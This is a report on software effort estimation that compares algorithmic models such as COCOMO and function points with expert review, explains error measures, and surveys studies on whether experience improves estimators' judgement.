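# Domain expertise and the review of algorithmic estimates in software projects

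## Algorithmic estimates and the people who review them

Software effort estimation is the prediction of how much working time a piece of software will take, usually in hours or person-months (one person working for one month). Organisations have used formulas for this since the 1960s, and statistical models, machine-learning systems and language models came later. An estimate is algorithmic if a formula or model produces the final number, and expert judgement if a person reaches that number by intuition, even after a series of orderly steps. Often a project manager or senior developer then uses their own judgement to accept, change or reject the algorithmic estimate. Few studies have directly tested whether experienced people do this better than novices, or what sort of experience helps.

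This report separates expert judgement from algorithmic estimates as Jørgensen (2007) does in his review, *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*. He looks only at the last step, where an understanding of the work becomes a number. If an estimator splits a project into forty activities and writes down every assumption, but gets the hours for each from a feeling about how long such things take, the result is still expert judgement. An estimate is algorithmic if a formula produces the final number, even when people guess most of the inputs, though Jørgensen warns that their optimism may then carry over into the output.

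### What an estimate is for

Clients need effort estimates to decide whether a system is worth paying for, suppliers need them to bid, and project managers need them to set budgets and decide how many people to assign. Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery (2008), in *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation*, add that the use of an estimate depends on the contract. A supplier uses it to work out how much functionality the money will cover if the price is fixed, or how much time and money the job needs if the product is fixed.

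Estimation errors are common, and most are underestimates. Jørgensen cites a review in which projects used on average 30–40% more effort than estimated. Bidding makes this worse, since the supplier with the most optimistic estimate is more likely to win the work.

The word "estimate" is also a source of confusion. Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy* reports that professionals use it to mean the planned effort, the budgeted effort, the most likely effort, or the effort that a project has an even chance of exceeding. Such values can differ widely. Jørgensen's *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias* describes a hypothetical project whose most likely effort is 162 hours, whose median is 209 and whose mean is 236. A reviewer who cuts a model's estimate from 236 hours to 162 may agree with the model and simply be giving the most likely effort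 instead of the mean.

### The main kinds of algorithmic estimate

The oldest kind is the parametric formula, which in its general form reads:

Effort = a × size^b × adjustment factor

Size is typically the number of lines of code, in thousands. The coefficient a sets the basic rate of effort. The exponent b sets how effort grows with size. When b is above 1, each extra line takes more effort than the last. The adjustment factor covers everything else the model takes into account, such as the complexity of the product, the skill of the team and the tools it uses. Modellers get a and b mainly by fitting the formula to completed projects. Calibration means fitting the formula to past projects from the organisation that will use it.

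The best-known formula of this type is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, explain that it replaced several 1970s models that multiplied size by a rate based on a single complexity rating. That rating was purely a matter of opinion, and in one such model, moving a project from the 80th to the 60th percentile of complexity roughly halved the estimate.

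The number of lines of code is hard to predict before the code is written, so function points measure size by what the software does for its users. *Software cost estimation* (Heemstra, 1992) describes the procedure. The estimator counts five things: inputs, outputs, inquiries, internal files and interfaces to other systems. Each is weighted by its complexity; an average input counts 4, an average output 5 and an average internal file 10. A system with 20 inputs, 10 outputs and 8 internal files, all average, scores 80 + 50 + 80 = 210. The estimator then rates 14 general characteristics from 0 to 5, adds up the ratings, and multiplies the score by 0.65 plus one hundredth of that sum. If the ratings add up to 40, the multiplier is 1.05 and the total is about 220 function points. One commercial tool used a figure of 105 lines of the business language COBOL per function point, which gives about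 23,000 lines for this system. That number can then be used in a formula like COCOMO.

Estimation by analogy uses completed projects that resemble the new one instead of a general formula. The result is an algorithmic estimate if a program picks the nearest matches from a database and computes the effort from them, but expert judgement if a manager remembers a similar job. Much of what organisations call analogy is probably expert judgement. In the Dutch field study that Heemstra reports, about 61% said they used analogy and 14% parametric models, yet only half of the organisations kept data on their projects. Later surveys found similar gaps. Most of the companies that Trendowicz and colleagues questioned had ten or fewer past projects to draw on.

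Scarce data is a problem for machine-learning systems too, since they learn the relation between project features and effort from examples. Boehm and Valerdi mention neural networks that came within 10% of the actual effort but often did much worse on projects outside the training set.

Language models may need fewer examples from a project than conventional models do. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the titles and descriptions of work items from 16 software projects and asked for story points. A story point is a unitless score that a development team gives an item for its relative effort, and it has meaning only on that team's scale. Without any examples, the best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with the developers' scores, against 0.32 for a conventional model trained on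 80% of each project's data. With five examples spread across the project's scale, the language model's correlation rose to 0.45. The language models dated from 2025 and two were lightweight versions, so newer ones may well do better. Even with newer models, however, this comparison would measure agreement with developers' estimates and would not directly measure accuracy in predicting hours worked.

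### One estimate worked through

Basic COCOMO, the simplest version, needs only a size and a project type. For what Boehm called an organic project, meaning a fairly small team working on familiar in-house ground, the formula is:

Effort in person-months = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05

KLOC stands for thousands of lines of code. For a system of 32 KLOC, the estimated effort is 2.4 × 32^1.05, or about 91 person-months. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology pair this effort formula with one for the schedule, 2.5 × effort^0.38, which gives about 14 months of calendar time. That implies an average team of six or seven people.

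Suppose a reviewer thinks 91 is too low. She can replace the output with 115, or she can raise the size input from 32 to 40 thousand lines, so that the formula returns about 115. The budget is the same either way, but if she overwrites the output she is claiming that the formula misses something about this project, whereas if she raises the size she is claiming that the software will be bigger than expected, which somebody can check later by counting the lines.

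Reviewers can also use their judgement on inputs other than size. If a reviewer reclassifies the project as embedded, Boehm's term for work under tight technical and operational constraints, the coefficients become 3.6 and 1.20, and the estimate for the same 32 thousand lines becomes about 230 person-months. The intermediate version of COCOMO adds 15 ratings, each with its own multiplier. The multiplier for programmer capability runs from 0.70 for a very strong team to 1.42 for a very weak one, so this rating alone can double the estimate. In *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing*, a thesis on military software costs, Sullivan and Darabond (1986) note that past size estimates have been wrong by as much as a factor of three.

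A small experiment in Heemstra's article supports the same point with real people. Fourteen experienced project leaders read the description of one project and used two commercial tools to estimate the effort it would take. The estimates from one tool, Before You Leap, averaged 27.7 person-months, with a standard deviation of 14.0. Since the leaders were using the same tool on the same project, the wide spread presumably reflects differences in what they entered.

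People can also quietly adjust a model's inputs to reach a number they already want. One of Boehm and Valerdi's tests of a good model is that it should be difficult to "jigger" into giving any desired result. Basic COCOMO does badly on this test. A manager who needs an estimate of 91 person-months to come down to 80 can enter 28 thousand lines of code instead of 32 thousand, get about 79, and present it as the model's own estimate.

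This formula is unsuitable for budgeting today. An online calculator hosted by the University of Houston–Clear Lake labels it obsolete and fit only for demonstration, and Boehm recommended it only for rough orders of magnitude. According to Sullivan and Darabond, its estimates fell within a factor of two of the actual figures for only 60% of the 63 projects used to develop it. Project managers' judgement, as well as curve fitting, shaped the model's parameters.

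### Measuring the error

The usual yardstick for accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each project, take the gap between estimate and actual effort, ignore its sign and divide by the actual effort. Then average over the n projects:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |actual − estimate| / actual

An estimate of 800 hours for a job that took 1,000 has a relative error of 20%. Software researchers often call the average size of these errors the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE).

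MAPE penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate cannot fall below zero, so the error for an underestimate cannexceed 100%, while the error for an overestimate has no limit. For a job that took 100 hours, estimates of 10 hours and 1,000 hours are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the first scores 90% and the second 900%. In an example from Jørgensen that is closer to daily work, a team estimates 1,000 hours. If the job takes 3,000 hours, the error is 67%, but if it takes 590, the error is 69%, so the estimate that led to a threefold overrun counts as the better one. He doubts that practitioners would agree.

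Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, ran four popular models on 15 completed projects from one consulting firm. Without calibration, their average errors ranged from 85% to 772%. An average error above 100% is possible only if some estimates were far too high. Estimating zero for every project would have given an average error of exactly 100%, lower than most of these results. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out the same absurdity for forecasts in general.

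A reviewer can also score better on this measure just by lowering estimates. Actual effort tends to have a long upper tail, since a few projects go badly wrong, and a log-normal curve describes it fairly well. Under that assumption, Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022) show in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)* that MAPE is a proper measure for estimates of the most likely effort but not for estimates of the median or the mean. In the hypothetical project above, an estimate of 162 hours would have the best expected score, even though the work would overrun it about seven times in ten. A reviewer who habitually cut a model's mean estimates towards such a figure would look more accurate but leave the budget too small.

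The problem also occurs outside software. In a simulation of time-series forecasting, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found that the top-ranked method for one type of data depended on whether the ranking used MAPE or another error measure.

### Judging, adjusting and relying

Reviewing an estimate involves three separate acts: judging whether the number is sound, adjusting it by changing the inputs or the output, and relying on it, wholly or partly, to decide what goes into the plan or the bid.

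People can judge, adjust or use an estimate without doing the other two. A developer may correctly judge that 91 person-months is too low but leave it unchanged because she has no better figure or the client has already seen this one. A manager may add 30% to every estimate without examining any of them. Jørgensen observes that project leaders who know about the 30% may subtract it in advance. A director may copy the 91 person-months into a bid without judging or adjusting the figure. An experiment on how well people spot bad estimates therefore doesn't measure how well they correct them.

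A reviewer over-relies on an algorithmic estimate by following it despite having good reason to depart from it, and under-relies on it by departing from it or ignoring it when following it would have been more accurate.

To measure how far people follow advice, researchers use a ratio called the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a developer first estimates 400 hours, then sees a model's estimate of 600 and settles on 450. She has moved 50 of the 200 hours between her estimate and the model's, so the weight she gave the advice is 50 / 200 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same.

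Whether a weight of 0.25 is good depends on how long the job actually takes. If it takes 620 hours, the developer would have done better to follow the model, but if it takes 410, her first estimate was closer than her final one. The formula also requires an estimate made before the person sees the advice. In an ordinary review, the reviewer often sees the model's number first, and it may pull their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring.

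In Heemstra's experiment, 14 project leaders estimated a project from their own knowledge, then used two tools, then gave a final estimate, so comparing their first and final estimates can show whether they moved towards the tools' advice. Their first estimates averaged 28.4 person-months and their final ones 27.7, although the estimates from the second tool, Estimacs, averaged 48.5. On average, they did not move towards the higher advice, though individuals may have moved in opposite directions. The real project was small, taking eight person-months, and Heemstra notes that most models are calibrated on medium and large projects.

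### The argument for expert review

Organisations that put an experienced person between a model and a budget usually do so for a reason that sounds like common sense. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Experience gives the reviewer skill or information relevant to the estimate.
2. The experienced reviewer can tell when the model is wrong.
3. The model's number does not capture the reviewer's judgement.
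4. The reviewer gives the model's number the right weight in the final estimate.

The conclusion is that experienced review guards against over-reliance.

The estimate of 91 person-months can illustrate each premise. Suppose the reviewer knows that two of the assigned developers built a nearly identical system last year. Under the first premise, she has contextual information, meaning a relevant fact that the model was not given. Jørgensen gives similar examples, including large differences in productivity between individual developers, which managers may know about and models seldom include. Under the second, she can judge from this fact that 91 is probably too high, because basic COCOMO has no term for a team that has done the job before. Under the third, she arrives at her own figure, say 60, from what she knows about the team, and would have reached much the same figure if the model's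 estimate had been 150. She may then keep her own number, adopt the model's or settle somewhere between, and the fourth premise is that her choice will reflect how much weight each deserves.

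## What counts as expertise in estimating software

The first premise of that argument, that experience gives a reviewer relevant skill or information, is hard to test because "experience" can mean several things. Four kinds of experience matter here, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Years in the profession are the easiest form of experience to count. Experience of closely similar projects is much narrower, because the person must have worked on software of the same kind and roughly the same size, preferably with the same technology and for the same sort of client. Domain expertise is knowledge of the kind of software, technology, client and team behind the estimate, and most of it comes from such projects. It can be partial, as when a developer knows insurance very well but doesn't know the programming language at all, or the other way round.

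Technical skill is the ability to write correct software quickly. It ought to help with estimating, because someone who cannot see how to build a system will struggle to list the steps, but a person can know how to do a job without knowing how long it will take. Knowledge of the estimating model is a separate kind of expertise. A reviewer who has it knows what each input means, what sort of projects the model's builders fitted it to, and what they left out. For instance, she would know how much COCOMO's result depends on the class of project, and would check the class before arguing about the total.

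### Five experienced managers and ten projects

An early experiment by Vicinanza, Mukhopadhyay and Prietula (1991), *Software-Effort Estimation*, suggests that long experience guarantees little. The researchers recruited five project managers from five companies. According to Jørgensen's review, each had worked in software for at least ten years, had managed and estimated projects, and was known among colleagues for consistently accurate estimates.

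Each manager worked alone and began by sorting 37 project attributes by their effect on effort. The managers then saw the data for ten completed projects, one at a time, and estimated the effort for each while thinking aloud. The projects were data-processing systems of 39,000 to 450,000 lines of code that had taken 23 to 1,107 person-months. The researchers also ran the projects through COCOMO and a function-point model without calibrating either.

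| Estimator | MAPE | Background and method |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 32.0% | Most experience of similar projects; reasoned by analogy |
| Manager B | 65.5% | Some experience of similar projects; started from a productivity rate |
| Function points | 107.4% | Uncalibrated model |
| Manager C | 140.6% | Some experience of similar projects; started from a productivity rate |
| Manager D | 146.1% | Some experience of similar projects; started from a productivity rate |
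| COCOMO | 758.2% | Uncalibrated model |
| Manager E | 1,106.7% | Came from military software; started from a productivity rate |

The researchers concluded that the managers estimated more accurately than the models, and the managers' average error was lower, at 298% compared with 433%. But the function-point model beat three of the five managers, and only two managers had errors below 100%, the error they would have had by estimating zero every time. Without Manager E, the managers' average error falls to 96%.

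The variation in error among the five managers is more informative than their average error. All had at least ten years of experience and a good reputation, but the least accurate manager's average error was about 35 times that of the most accurate. A company that chose a reviewer by seniority and reputation could have picked either one.

Experience of similar projects is the most likely reason for the gap. Manager A had the most and Manager E had none, which Jørgensen offers as a possible explanation for E's errors. Lack of such experience could cause these errors because four of the managers started from a productivity rate and corrected it for the particulars of the project. A manager who assumes 500 lines of code per person-month would estimate 200 person-months for a system of 100,000 lines, and might add 20% because the team is new. A manager who learnt the trade on slow, heavily checked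 work, where 50 lines a month is normal, would start from 2,000 person-months for the same system, and a 20% correction is too small to offset a tenfold difference.

Manager A used the function-point data to recall a similar past project and based the estimate on it. It is hard to tell whether the method or the manager's experience deserves the credit, because reasoning by analogy depends on remembering similar projects.

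Manager A's lead probably wasn't luck, although picking the best of five after seeing the results can overstate the winner's accuracy. On five further projects from the same collection, this manager's average error was 30.7%, almost the same as before. Vicinanza, Prietula and Mukhopadhyay (1990), in *Case-Based Reasoning in Software Effort Estimation*, turned the manager's approach into a computer program called Estor. The program finds a similar past project, copies its effort figure, lists the differences between the two projects and applies a rule to each difference. One rule adds 20% if the earlier project had a small staff and the new one has a large staff.

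Estor's average error on the five new projects was 52.8%, lower than either conventional model's but clearly higher than the manager's. Sometimes it picked a different past project from the one the manager chose, and sometimes it had no rule for a difference that mattered. The researchers had learned little about how to choose a good match from listening to the manager think aloud. Estor had the method but only part of the knowledge, so its weaker results suggest that much of the manager's accuracy came from the knowledge. Vicinanza and colleagues thought the program would almost certainly fail on embedded military systems without added knowledge of that field.

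Five managers is a very small sample, and they worked in unusual conditions. They knew the finished size of each system in advance, but they had no written requirements and no client to question. Having these might help managers estimate better, whether or not they have good domain expertise.

### Remembering a similar project

*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* gives a closer view of what people need to remember when they estimate. Jørgensen filmed seven teams at the Norwegian branch of a large consultancy, each made up of an experienced project manager and one or two developers. The teams estimated two of the company's own projects, which took 1,340 and 766 hours. They estimated one bottom-up, adding together estimates for the separate activities, and the other top-down, estimating the project as a whole, ideally by comparing it with earlier ones.

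Two teams recalled similar projects and the hours they had taken, and their top-down estimates were each 12% off. Two other teams recalled a similar project but not its effort, and they missed by 60% and 109%. The three teams that recalled nothing similar missed by 25%, 64% and 75%.

One of the two accurate teams may simply have been better at estimating, since it missed by only 14% when it worked bottom-up on the other project. The second team's bottom-up estimate missed by 40%, worse than the 26% average for such estimates, so its accurate top-down estimate probably came from the projects it remembered.

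A vague memory of a similar project did not help these teams unless they also remembered the hours it took. All the useful comparisons came from memory. The company had a database of completed projects, but no team found a match in it. The teams spent 19% of their top-down discussion looking for similar projects, and they often could not settle whether an old project was comparable in size because they had no standard measure of size. Two successes among seven teams are weak evidence, and Jørgensen calls the study explorative. He advises estimating bottom-up unless the estimators have experience of very similar projects or can get information about them.

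McDonald (2005) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *The Impact of Project Planning Team Experience on Software Project Cost Estimates*, which analysed the cost estimates of 135 teams in a planning exercise. Among teams with no member who had worked on a similar project, estimates rose with the team's average experience. Among teams with at least one member who had, average experience mattered less, and the estimates were close to those of the most experienced teams. Having one person who had worked on a similar project seems to have affected a team's estimate about as much as a great deal of general experience.

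The less experienced teams gave lower estimates mainly because they left out tasks that other teams included and assumed shorter durations. This suggests that years in the profession help somewhat, since people who have seen more projects apparently forget less of the work. However, McDonald's result concerns the size of the estimates, not their accuracy. Most software projects overrun, so the higher estimates may well have been more accurate, but a team can also estimate too high.

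### Technical skill

*Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill* (Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, 2019) examines whether good programmers are good estimators. The researchers hired 104 Java developers from a Polish and a Ukrainian company to estimate four larger tasks, each a small system to build from scratch, and five small ones, mostly changes to existing code. The developers then carried out the small tasks as a test of programming skill.

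The least skilled quarter of developers gave the lowest estimates for the larger tasks, averaging 43 hours. The next three quarters, in order of increasing skill, averaged 95, 107 and 66 hours. For the small tasks, the least skilled quarter gave the highest estimates, averaging 278 minutes, and the most skilled gave the lowest, averaging 112 minutes. All four groups' estimates for the small tasks were far too high, as the median correct solution took less than 40 minutes on every task. Nearly all the developers succeeded on one of these tasks, adding a feature to a coffee machine program, so the groups can be compared fairly on it. The least skilled quarter overestimated the time for that task by a median of 464 minutes, and the most skilled by 48 minutes.

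The more skilled developers clearly estimated small jobs better. Their estimates for larger jobs are harder to judge because none of the developers built the systems. Six companies had earlier built one of them, a web system for information about scientific articles, in a median of 215 hours. The least skilled quarter of developers estimated 40 hours for it, the most skilled quarter 58, and the quarter just below the top came closest at 98. A very good programmer may need fewer hours than most, but a budget has to cover whoever does the work. Low skill looks like a warning sign for estimates of larger jobs, but high skill is less assurance of an accurate estimate than one might hope.

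Years of experience and job grades were weak guides to skill as well. When two developers differed in length of experience, the one with more years had the higher test score about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The companies' grades of junior, intermediate and senior did slightly worse, at 57%, and 26% of the seniors scored in the bottom quarter. Developers in that quarter also rated their own estimating skill higher than those in the two middle quarters rated theirs.

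Members of the seven consultancy teams rated how much they knew about solving the design and programming problems. Jørgensen found no clear link between these ratings and accuracy, though the sample was small. Four of the fourteen estimates came from teams where somebody claimed to know "very much", and they missed by 12%, 21%, 60% and 109%. Those teams also gave narrower effort ranges, which contained the actual effort in one case out of four, compared with five out of ten for the other estimates. In nearly every team, the member with the most technical knowledge was content with the final number, which Jørgensen takes as a sign that such people have the most influence on it. If so, the best programmer at a review may have more influence on the estimate than their skill at estimating hours justifies.

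### Knowing the estimating model

There is little evidence on this kind of expertise, and most of it is indirect. There is no sign that the 14 project leaders in Heemstra's experiment had been trained to use the two tools. Jørgensen notes that their estimates varied almost as much with the models as without them.

His review also includes a field study of 26 projects at a company with a team dedicated to function-point estimation. The team's estimates had an average error of 10%, compared with 20% for expert judgement. Following the same function-point method exactly as textbooks prescribe gave an error of 58%. Jørgensen suggests that the team did better than the textbook method because its members either put good judgement into the inputs or, in effect, blended the model's output with their own opinion. They also knew the company, so their success cannot show how much knowledge of the model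 helps by itself.

The experiment with the five managers is a useful contrast. The researchers ran COCOMO themselves and presumably knew it well, but its average error was still 758%. A skill score that Hannay presents in *Better Software Effort Estimation* helps to show what went wrong:

Skill score = r² − (r − s_est / s_act)² − ((m_est − m_act) / s_act)²

Here r is the correlation between estimates and actual effort, s_est and s_act are their standard deviations, and m_est and m_act are their means. The first term raises the score when an estimator can tell large jobs from small ones. The second lowers it if the estimates vary too much or too little, and the third lowers it if they are too high or too low on average. A perfect estimator scores 1.

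The regression results that Vicinanza and colleagues published for the ten projects are enough to calculate the first two terms. For Manager A, r² is 0.95 and the deduction for spread is about 0.06. For COCOMO, r² is 0.70, which is better than the function-point model's 0.60, but the deduction for spread is about 19 because its estimates varied roughly five times as much as the actual effort did. COCOMO put the projects in a fairly sensible order but got the scale badly wrong. A COCOMO estimate of 1,000 person-months corresponds to an actual effort of about 146 person-months on the line that best fits the ten projects.

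A reviewer who knew that the model's estimates were about six or seven times too high, at least for projects like these, could have divided them by that factor to get something roughly usable. Knowing only the formula and its inputs would have given the reviewer no reason to do this. The model has to be calibrated against the organisation's own completed projects, so knowing it well includes knowing whether anybody has calibrated it.

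### Past accuracy and job role

An organisation can also ignore credentials and look at how accurately people have estimated before. Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke, in *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, hired twenty professionals to estimate and complete five programming tasks, one after another. For every possible pair, the researchers used the two people's average errors on the first three tasks to predict which would be more over-optimistic on the last two, and they were right 68% of the time. Jørgensen's review gives the correlation between past and future accuracy in this group as 0.40, which means that past accuracy accounted for about 16% of the variation in future accuracy.

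That is modest, but the other signs tested on these professionals did worse. Programming speed, used as a measure of skill, identified the more optimistic of two people 56% of the time, as did asking people how optimistic they were. Confidence did better, at 61%, but the more confident estimators were the more over-optimistic ones. Most of the twenty thought the actual effort was at least 60% likely to fall within 10% of their estimate, but it did so only 15% of the time.

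A track record should cover several tasks, because these developers seemed to overreact to their latest result and became more cautious after an overrun. A track record might also predict better in an ordinary company, since these twenty developers had similar backgrounds and skills, which made them harder to tell apart. But they were estimating their own work on small tasks, while a reviewer usually judges a larger job that other people will do. Hannay argues that estimating skill in general is too weak a signal among all the biases that affect an estimate, and that doing more estimating isn't enough to make people good at it.

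Job role matters too. In *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*, Moløkken-Østvold (2004) describes an experiment at a Norwegian web-development company in which project managers and developers, the people closest to the technical work, gave more optimistic and less realistic estimates than sales managers and user analysts. This is one experiment at one company, but it fits other signs that technical knowledge does not protect against optimism.

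Estimation accuracy also varies among technical staff. In *Regression Models of Software Development Effort Estimation Accuracy and Bias*, Jørgensen collected data on 49 tasks at a Norwegian web-development company, where the average error was 27%. Other things being equal, developers' errors were 13 percentage points larger than project leaders'. Estimators who took no part in the work also had errors 13 points larger than those who did, which is a concern for reviewers because they seldom write the code themselves.

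The project leaders were nevertheless more prone to underestimate. When Jørgensen asked why, they said that a slightly low estimate pushes people to work efficiently. Part of what looked like optimism may therefore have been a management tactic, and a reviewer in that role might cut a model's estimate without believing that the work will take less time. All these differences are uncertain, because the model of accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation and the individual effects were statistically weak.

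### A banking manager reviews a game engine

Suppose a manager with twenty years in banking systems has to review an estimate from the basic COCOMO model for a game engine, the software that draws a game's graphics and simulates its world fast enough to keep up with the player. The expected size is 60 thousand lines of code. Someone has classed the project as embedded because of its tight limits on memory and time, so the estimate is 3.6 × 60^1.20, or about 490 person-months. This looks far too high to the manager, because in her experience a banking system of that size would take about 180 person-months.

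An estimator who has spent years on banking software brings some useful experience to reviewing an estimate for a game engine. She may notice that the size figure covers only the engine and leaves out the tools that artists will need, or that nobody has planned for testing on different machines. But she has not worked on closely similar projects. She may have built account and payment systems that an online game could use, but those are not part of the engine. She may also have plenty of technical skill, but she acquired it on transactions and records, so it is weak evidence of whether she could write fast graphics code. Her track record has the same limitation. The correlation of 0.40 came from people who estimated one programming task after another, and it may not carry over from banks to games.

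Whether she knows the estimating model is a separate question. If she does, she will quickly see why its estimate differs from hers. With the organic class, the formula gives 2.4 × 60^1.05, or about 177 person-months, almost exactly her own figure. The estimates therefore differ because of one input, the class of project. But to decide whether a game engine belongs among tightly constrained systems, she needs to know about game engines, and knowing the model doesn't give her that knowledge.

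The banking manager's position resembles that of Manager E, who went from military software to data processing. E's average error must have come from enormous overestimates, as one would expect from someone used to slower work. The banking manager is moving the other way, from ordinary business systems to more constrained ones, so her estimate of 180 is more likely to be too low. The model's figure of 490 is also doubtful, because the formula is far older than modern game engines, but that doesn't support her estimate.

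Suppose a developer on the same team has only three years in the profession but worked on an engine of about this size and remembers that it took 350 person-months. The developer has better grounds than the manager for changing the estimate, though most companies would call the manager the expert and let her settle it.

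## Why years of experience may not improve judgement

The banking manager has worked on few game engines, and her twenty years of projects may not have made her a better judge of software effort in general either. People learn from experience when they soon find out how a judgement turned out, when the same causes keep having the same effects, and when they can tell which cause produced which result, but software projects rarely meet any of these conditions.

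### What learning from experience requires

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein began on opposite sides of the argument about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on when to trust it. Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement, and Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. For example, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because the infections had real early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. But experts who forecast political events years ahead did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because nobody can predict such events.

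Kahneman and Klein also discuss a review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they judged stayed the same. Many professionals are skilled at only part of their work. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, just as a good programmer may be poor at predicting how many hours a task will take.

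*Why relying on experience could actually harm your business* (Sengupta, 2015) contrasts managers with a child learning to ride a bicycle, who falls off at once and knows why. Managers wait much longer for results, see only some of what caused them, and cannot rely on similar actions to produce similar outcomes.

The 32-thousand-line system from the earlier COCOMO example would take about 14 months. A manager who ran such projects one after another would finish only eight in ten years. In that time her company would probably change its tools, its clients and most of its developers, so the effort per thousand lines that she learnt on the second project might be wrong by the seventh. The causes of an overrun are also hard to separate. If a project overruns by 40%, the estimate may have been too low, the client may have added features, or the best developer may have left. The manager sees only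 the total, and she can't repeat the project with one of these causes removed.

Small tasks give faster feedback, since a developer who estimates two hours for a repair learns the same day whether the estimate was right. But someone can become good at estimating repairs without learning how much time a large project will lose to coordination and late hiring.

### Experienced managers in a simulated project

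Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Van Wassenhove (2008), in *The Experience Trap*, asked several hundred experienced project managers to run a software project in a computer simulation. Most of them delivered late, over budget and with many defects. Most also acknowledged that the simulation's problems resembled ones they had met on real projects, so it is hard to blame the results on an unrealistic game. According to an article of the same name in INSEAD Knowledge, published by the business school where two of the researchers taught, many of the managers then received feedback, played again and made the same mistakes.

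The researchers give three causes for this failure to learn, each with its own simulation. One is the delay between a decision and its effect. Eight to Late's *Do project managers learn from experience?* (2008), a detailed review on a management blog, describes a simulated project whose requirements grew while managers decided how many people to hire at set intervals. New staff took time to arrive and more time to become useful, and the longer these delays were, the worse the hiring decisions became. If a new developer takes two months to arrive and another month to learn the system, a decision made in March has its effect in June, after the manager has made several others.

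Managers who saw graphs of defects found over time made more timely staffing decisions. So they could learn, or at least decide better, when somebody showed them how the parts of the project were connected. In related research, seven professional software managers thought aloud while running a simulation of a real NASA project. Despite their experience, they generally struggled to form an accurate picture of those connections.

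Another cause is unreliable estimates, which affect every later decision about staff and time. In a simulation, managers' estimates stayed too cautious even when the project was going well. The researchers took this as a sign that managers try to secure extra people or time regardless of the data. If they are right, the caution is weaker evidence of poor judgement, because it may be a bargaining habit that makes sense in a company that cuts every request.

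The last cause is attachment to the original goal. The researchers enlarged the project after it had started and let the managers revise their targets, but no manager did. When managers kept a low budget for the enlarged project, they neglected quality assurance, and both defects and costs rose. Habits from work may also contribute. INSEAD Knowledge reports that managers often know from the start that their targets are unreliable, but that business culture discourages them from renegotiating.

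Eight to Late objects that a simulator leaves out personal relationships, office culture and the informal conversations in which a good manager learns what the reports omit. This is a fair reason to doubt that the game measures general skill at running projects. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the result on hiring, because real projects have the same delays and far more activity that obscures them.

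A more serious limit is the lack of a clear comparison with novices. *PM Effectiveness*, a blog post about the research (Peixoto de Azevedo, 2008), reports that experienced managers did not outperform less experienced ones. But it gives no figures, and "less experienced" could mean managers with fewer years in the job rather than novices. Neither Eight to Late nor INSEAD Knowledge mentions a novice group. Without one, the research shows only that veterans performed poorly and repeated their mistakes. Novices might have done just as well or much worse.

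### How an estimate changes the project it predicts

Researchers have also used the simulator to study anchoring. It is based on a model that Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built after a field study of project managers in five organisations. In *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, Abdel-Hamid (1990) used the model to work out what would have happened to a real project if it had begun with a different estimate. The project produced software for controlling a NASA satellite. NASA initially expected the software to have 16,000 instructions and take 1,100 person-days, but the finished system had 24,400 instructions and had taken 2,200 person-days.

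In the model, an estimate affects the final effort as follows:

1. Managers divide the estimated effort by the time available to decide how many people they need. For a schedule of 237 working days, an estimate of 3,500 person-days calls for about 15 people, and an estimate of 1,305 calls for five or six.
2. The number of people, and when they join, affects how much time the project loses to overhead. A bigger team spends more time communicating. New members need training from experienced ones, who get less of their own work done meanwhile.
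3. The estimate also affects how hard people work. A team that seems to be behind schedule puts in more effort, while a team with time to spare takes longer breaks or adds features that nobody needs.
4. The final effort is the result of all this as well as of the size of the software.

Abdel-Hamid then imagined NASA choosing between two estimating tools by testing them on the finished project. Basic COCOMO estimates 1,305 person-days for a system of this size, and an invented tool called WHIZ estimates 3,500. The usual test compares both figures with the 2,200 person-days the project took. Abdel-Hamid also ran the simulated project twice more, once from each estimate, keeping the planned schedule at 237 days.

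| | COCOMO | WHIZ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, in person-days | 1,305 | 3,500 |
| Error against the real project's 2,200 | 40.6% | 59% |
| Final effort in a simulation that starts from this estimate | 2,588 | 3,516 |
| Error against that final effort | 49.6% | 0.5% |

COCOMO is more accurate on the usual test, but in the simulations WHIZ is almost exactly right. An estimate may match the final effort because it predicted how much work the software needed, or because managers planned for that much work and the project used it. The project that started from WHIZ's estimate took 928 more person-days than the one that started from COCOMO's to produce the same software. Some of the extra effort helped it finish sooner, in 243 days instead of 316. But anyone who compared only the estimated and final effort would see a nearly perfect estimate and have no reason to ask whether the project could have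 used less effort.

In a second experiment, Abdel-Hamid gave the simulated project the correct size from the start and a schedule of 380 days, the time the real project had taken. He then gradually lowered the effort estimate from 2,200 person-days. The final effort also fell until the estimate reached about 1,900. With estimates below that, the final effort rose because the project started with too few people and had to hire more people late in the work. Starting from 1,900 instead of 2,200 would have saved 234 person-days, or 10.6%.

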